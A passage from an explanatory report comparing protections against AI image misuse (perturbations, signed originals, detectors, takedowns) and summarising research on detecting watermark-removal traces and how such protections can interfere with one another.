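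| Intimate picture | Perturbation | She, before posting | The picture exists | Not for copies people have saved |
| | Signed original | As for the arrest scene | She cannot easily prove that it is a forgery | The original may convince her employer, but the injury remains |
| | Detector | The platform, when someone posts the picture | She has to find it herself | A later scan may find copies, after people have seen them |
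| | Takedown and hash matching | She, once she finds a copy; then the platform, within 48 hours | Copies keep circulating | She can report each new copy |
| Copied style | Perturbation | She, before posting each work | The LoRA learns her style | Only for new work |
| | Signed original | She, when publishing | A buyer may take a copy for her work | She can sign old work now, which proves less about its origin |
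| | Detector | The buyer or marketplace, before a sale | A buyer may take a copy for a real photograph | An update helps with later sales |

Late evidence is still useful against the arrest scene. If she publishes the original a day later, viewers can compare the pictures and see what the stranger added, although some will never see the correction. For the intimate picture, late evidence can only help to get copies removed.

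### Do the protections work better together?

The argument for combining them is that each leaves a gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential as evidence of origin when present and "silent when absent", and recommends using it alongside watermarks and logs. This recommendation is a design principle rather than a test result, but Yu and colleagues' data on real forgeries offer some support for it. A dedicated detector caught a third of the forgeries that the best general-purpose AI model missed.

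The strongest new evidence shows that trying to remove a picture's watermark can leave a clue to its origin. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six published removal methods to recognise pictures processed with that method. Every detector caught at least 99% of such pictures at a target false positive rate of 1%. Of 750 pictures from five of the methods, only one had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped the detector. *RemTraceNet* (2026) also found detectable traces of removal.

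These detectors learned from the output of known removal methods, so an unknown method poses the same problem as an unknown image generator. For one removal method, JPEG compression cut the share of pictures caught from almost 100% to 70%. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised assumptions, a method could remove a watermark without leaving a trace. *RemTraceNet* did not test whether its detector can tell deliberate removal from every kind of innocent processing. This matters because an owner might clean up a genuine photograph with similar software.

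Most importantly, this combination only works on images that had a watermark to begin with. It could catch someone who generates an image with a cooperative online service and then tries to remove the watermark, but not someone who uses an unknown open-weight model that never added one.

The protections can also interfere with each other. The woman has to add her perturbation before the final signature, because any later change to the image would make it fail the hash check. A detector might mistake the perturbation's unusual fine grain for a sign of generation and flag her genuine photograph. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* proposes a test that could reveal such conflicts. Researchers would follow one picture from its creation, through realistic handling, to a dispute over it. They would give each reviewer only the evidence that person would normally have and record whether the reviewer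 decided correctly.
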